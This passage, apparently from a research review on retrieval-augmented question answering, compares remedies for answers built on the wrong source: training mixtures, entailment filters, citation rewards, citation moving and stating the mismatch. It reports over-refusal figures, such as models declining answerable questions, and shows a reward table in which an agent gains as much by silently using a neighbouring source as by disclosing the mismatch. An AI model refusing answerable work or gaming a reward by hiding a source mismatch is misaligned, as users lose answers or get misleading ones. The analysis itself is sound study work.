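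Some of that advantage came from practice on the task. To isolate the effect of the mixture, the researchers trained another model on only top-ranked passages. The mixture improved average accuracy by 3.2 percentage points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.4 points when they were low-ranked results for the right question, which are more like neighbouring sources. In a sample of errors made without the training, the model's wrong answer appeared in the passage 77% of the time for low-ranked results and 37% for random ones. The mixture therefore seems to help mainly with unrelated text, although some low-ranked passages probably contained the correct answer, which left fewer errors to fix.

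The training target is always the correct answer, even when the passage is useless, so the model learns to fall back on its memory. This limits the training's value for search, because the model can't recall a fact it never learned. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) instead uses abstention as the target when no passage supports the correct answer.

For models that developers can't retrain, Yoran and colleagues tested an entailment filter. The system answers twice, with and without the passage, and uses the first answer only if the passage supports it. Otherwise, it uses the answer from the model's memory. The filter prevented bad passages from lowering accuracy, but it also discarded useful ones. In about half of the cases the researchers examined where it had rejected a helpful passage, the filter was plainly wrong.

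### Rewarding supported claims

Training can also reward a model for citing evidence that supports what it writes. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a medical search agent with 7 billion parameters. When they rewarded only correct final answers, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of claims with no citation or with one that did not support them also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. Khan and Bhuyan had found little change in citations after similar training, but they measured a different fault: whether planted words could move a citation.

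The full version of the reward is:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × relevance + 0.5 × support − 0.1 × (searches / 8)

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gate is 1 only if an entailment model finds that each claim's own citations support it, so a correct answer with one unsupported claim gets no credit for accuracy. Relevance is the share of searches that returned text similar to the query. Support is the average entailment score, or −0.5 if any claim fails. The last term discourages unnecessary searches.

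With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7% and accuracy was 75.1%. Two physicians also checked 300 cited claims and judged 29.9% unsupported for the version trained only on correct answers and 5.2% for the full version. The sample included extra claims that the automatic judge had flagged, so these figures confirm the gap between the versions but not the overall rates.

The full version also depended more on its sources. When the researchers replaced the retrieved text with text for other questions, its accuracy fell by 16.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the other version.

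None of this directly tests retrieval substitution. The reward's relevance term uses cosine similarity, which can give a neighbouring source a high score. The formula shows what the training would encourage in some invented cases, assuming that two searches both return similar text and that any supported claim gets full marks.

| Agent's response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 1.7 |
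| Wrong answer, every claim supported by a neighbouring source | 0.7 |
| Neighbouring source reported and the mismatch pointed out, but no correct answer | 0.7 |
| Correct answer, one claim unsupported | −0.1 |
| No claims, because no suitable source turned up | −0.1 |

The agent gets the most reward for finding the right source, which discourages substitution. But if it can't find that source, it gets as much reward for using a neighbouring one without saying so as for explaining the mismatch, and either gets more than making no claims. A developer could change this by adding a reward for explaining the mismatch.

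### Moving citations afterwards

Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *CiteFix*, corrected citations after the model had written its answer. They first examined facts that the cited documents did not support. For one model, another document returned by the search supported about 80% of these facts, so the model had cited the wrong document rather than made the facts up.

CiteFix splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with every retrieved document, and moves the citation to the closest match. One version scores a document as follows:

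score = 0.8 × words shared with the claim + 0.2 × search score for the question

For that model, this version increased the number of correctly cited facts by 13.6% and the researchers' overall measure of answer quality by 15.5%. But a model that already cited well did worse with it. The test used only 50 questions, so each of these changes probably came from a handful of answers.

Moving a citation can't correct an answer that rests on the wrong document. Suppose a model says that the Kelmo 3, a fictional kettle, has a two-year warranty. It took the figure from a page about the Kelmo 2 but cites a review of the Kelmo 3 that doesn't mention a warranty. A reader who opens the review will find no support for the answer and may become suspicious. CiteFix would probably move the citation to the Kelmo 2 page, which contains the words "two-year warranty". The answer would still be wrong for the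 Kelmo 3, but it would look better supported.

The new citation shows where the figure came from, so a careful reader could notice the different model number. But CiteFix can cite only documents the search has already returned, so it can't find a missing Kelmo 3 manual. It also gives each claim as many citations as before, even if no document supports the claim.

### Naming the mismatch

The simplest remedy is to state in the answer how the source differs from what the user asked for, as in "I found a trial of drug Y, not drug X." This works even when no suitable source exists, and the system doesn't have to discard anything.

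The model or a separate checker still has to notice the mismatch. An entity-attribution check could detect it for names, and a program could then add the warning or send the answer back for rewriting. Nobody appears to have tested the two together.

There also seems to be no published rate for how often current systems point out such a mismatch. The nearest figures are for admitting that an answer is missing (56.4% on average with retrieval in the Minecraft test) and for noticing a false detail in a question (36–80% in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues). A model can do either without explaining what its source covers.

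Most tests sort replies only into answers and refusals. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, adds a "hedge" category between the two, drawing on the idea of partial abstention, in which a model declines to answer and then answers anyway. That category could still mix good and bad replies. For example, it could include both "I found no warranty for the Kelmo 3, but the Kelmo 2 has two years" and "I found no warranty for the Kelmo 3, but it is two years", though only the first tells the user that the two-year warranty is for a different product.

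### The cost of refusing

A system that refuses more often makes fewer substitutions, but it also refuses questions it could have answered. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of unnecessary abstention, at 25.9%, compared with 21.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But Claude also abstained correctly in every case where the sources contradicted each other.

Thakur and colleagues measured the trade-off in models trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B declined to answer 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

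Suppose a system receives 1,000 questions, of which 100 have no answer in its documents or its memory. At these rates, the training would prevent about 54 unsupported replies, but the system would decline about 508 answerable questions. Not all of those refusals would replace a correct answer, because the original model would have declined or wrongly answered some of the same questions, and in the Minecraft test the search missed the needed passage for 9% of answerable questions. Still, the trade-off looks poor unless a wrong answer is much more harmful than no answer, as it might be for a question about a drug's dose.

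### Time, money and useful neighbours

The added delay varies widely between methods. Corrective RAG increased generation time from 0.36 to 0.51 seconds per question, not counting search time. MedAgent-R1 took 8.1 seconds, compared with 4.5 for its base model with ordinary RAG. CiteFix's word-matching version took no more than 0.015 seconds for 90% of claims. Asking a language model to choose each citation could take 1.6 seconds per claim, which adds up in a long report.

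Training time also varies. Yoran and colleagues trained each model in a few hours, while the reinforcement learning for MedAgent-R1 took about 55 hours on eight high-end processors. A remedy can also save money. In the CiteFix study, one model with corrected citations did better than an uncorrected model that cost 12 times as much to run.

A less obvious drawback of strict filters is that they can hide a useful related source. If no one has tested drug X in children, for example, a doctor may want to know about a trial of a similar drug.

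In the disease study, pages that named only the disease family came with more wrong answers, but also with nearly twice as many right ones. But when Rayeed and colleagues took away the list of options, no model could give the exact disease from such a page. A model could keep the useful information without guessing by replying that lovastatin treats hyperlipidemia, but that the page doesn't specify which form.
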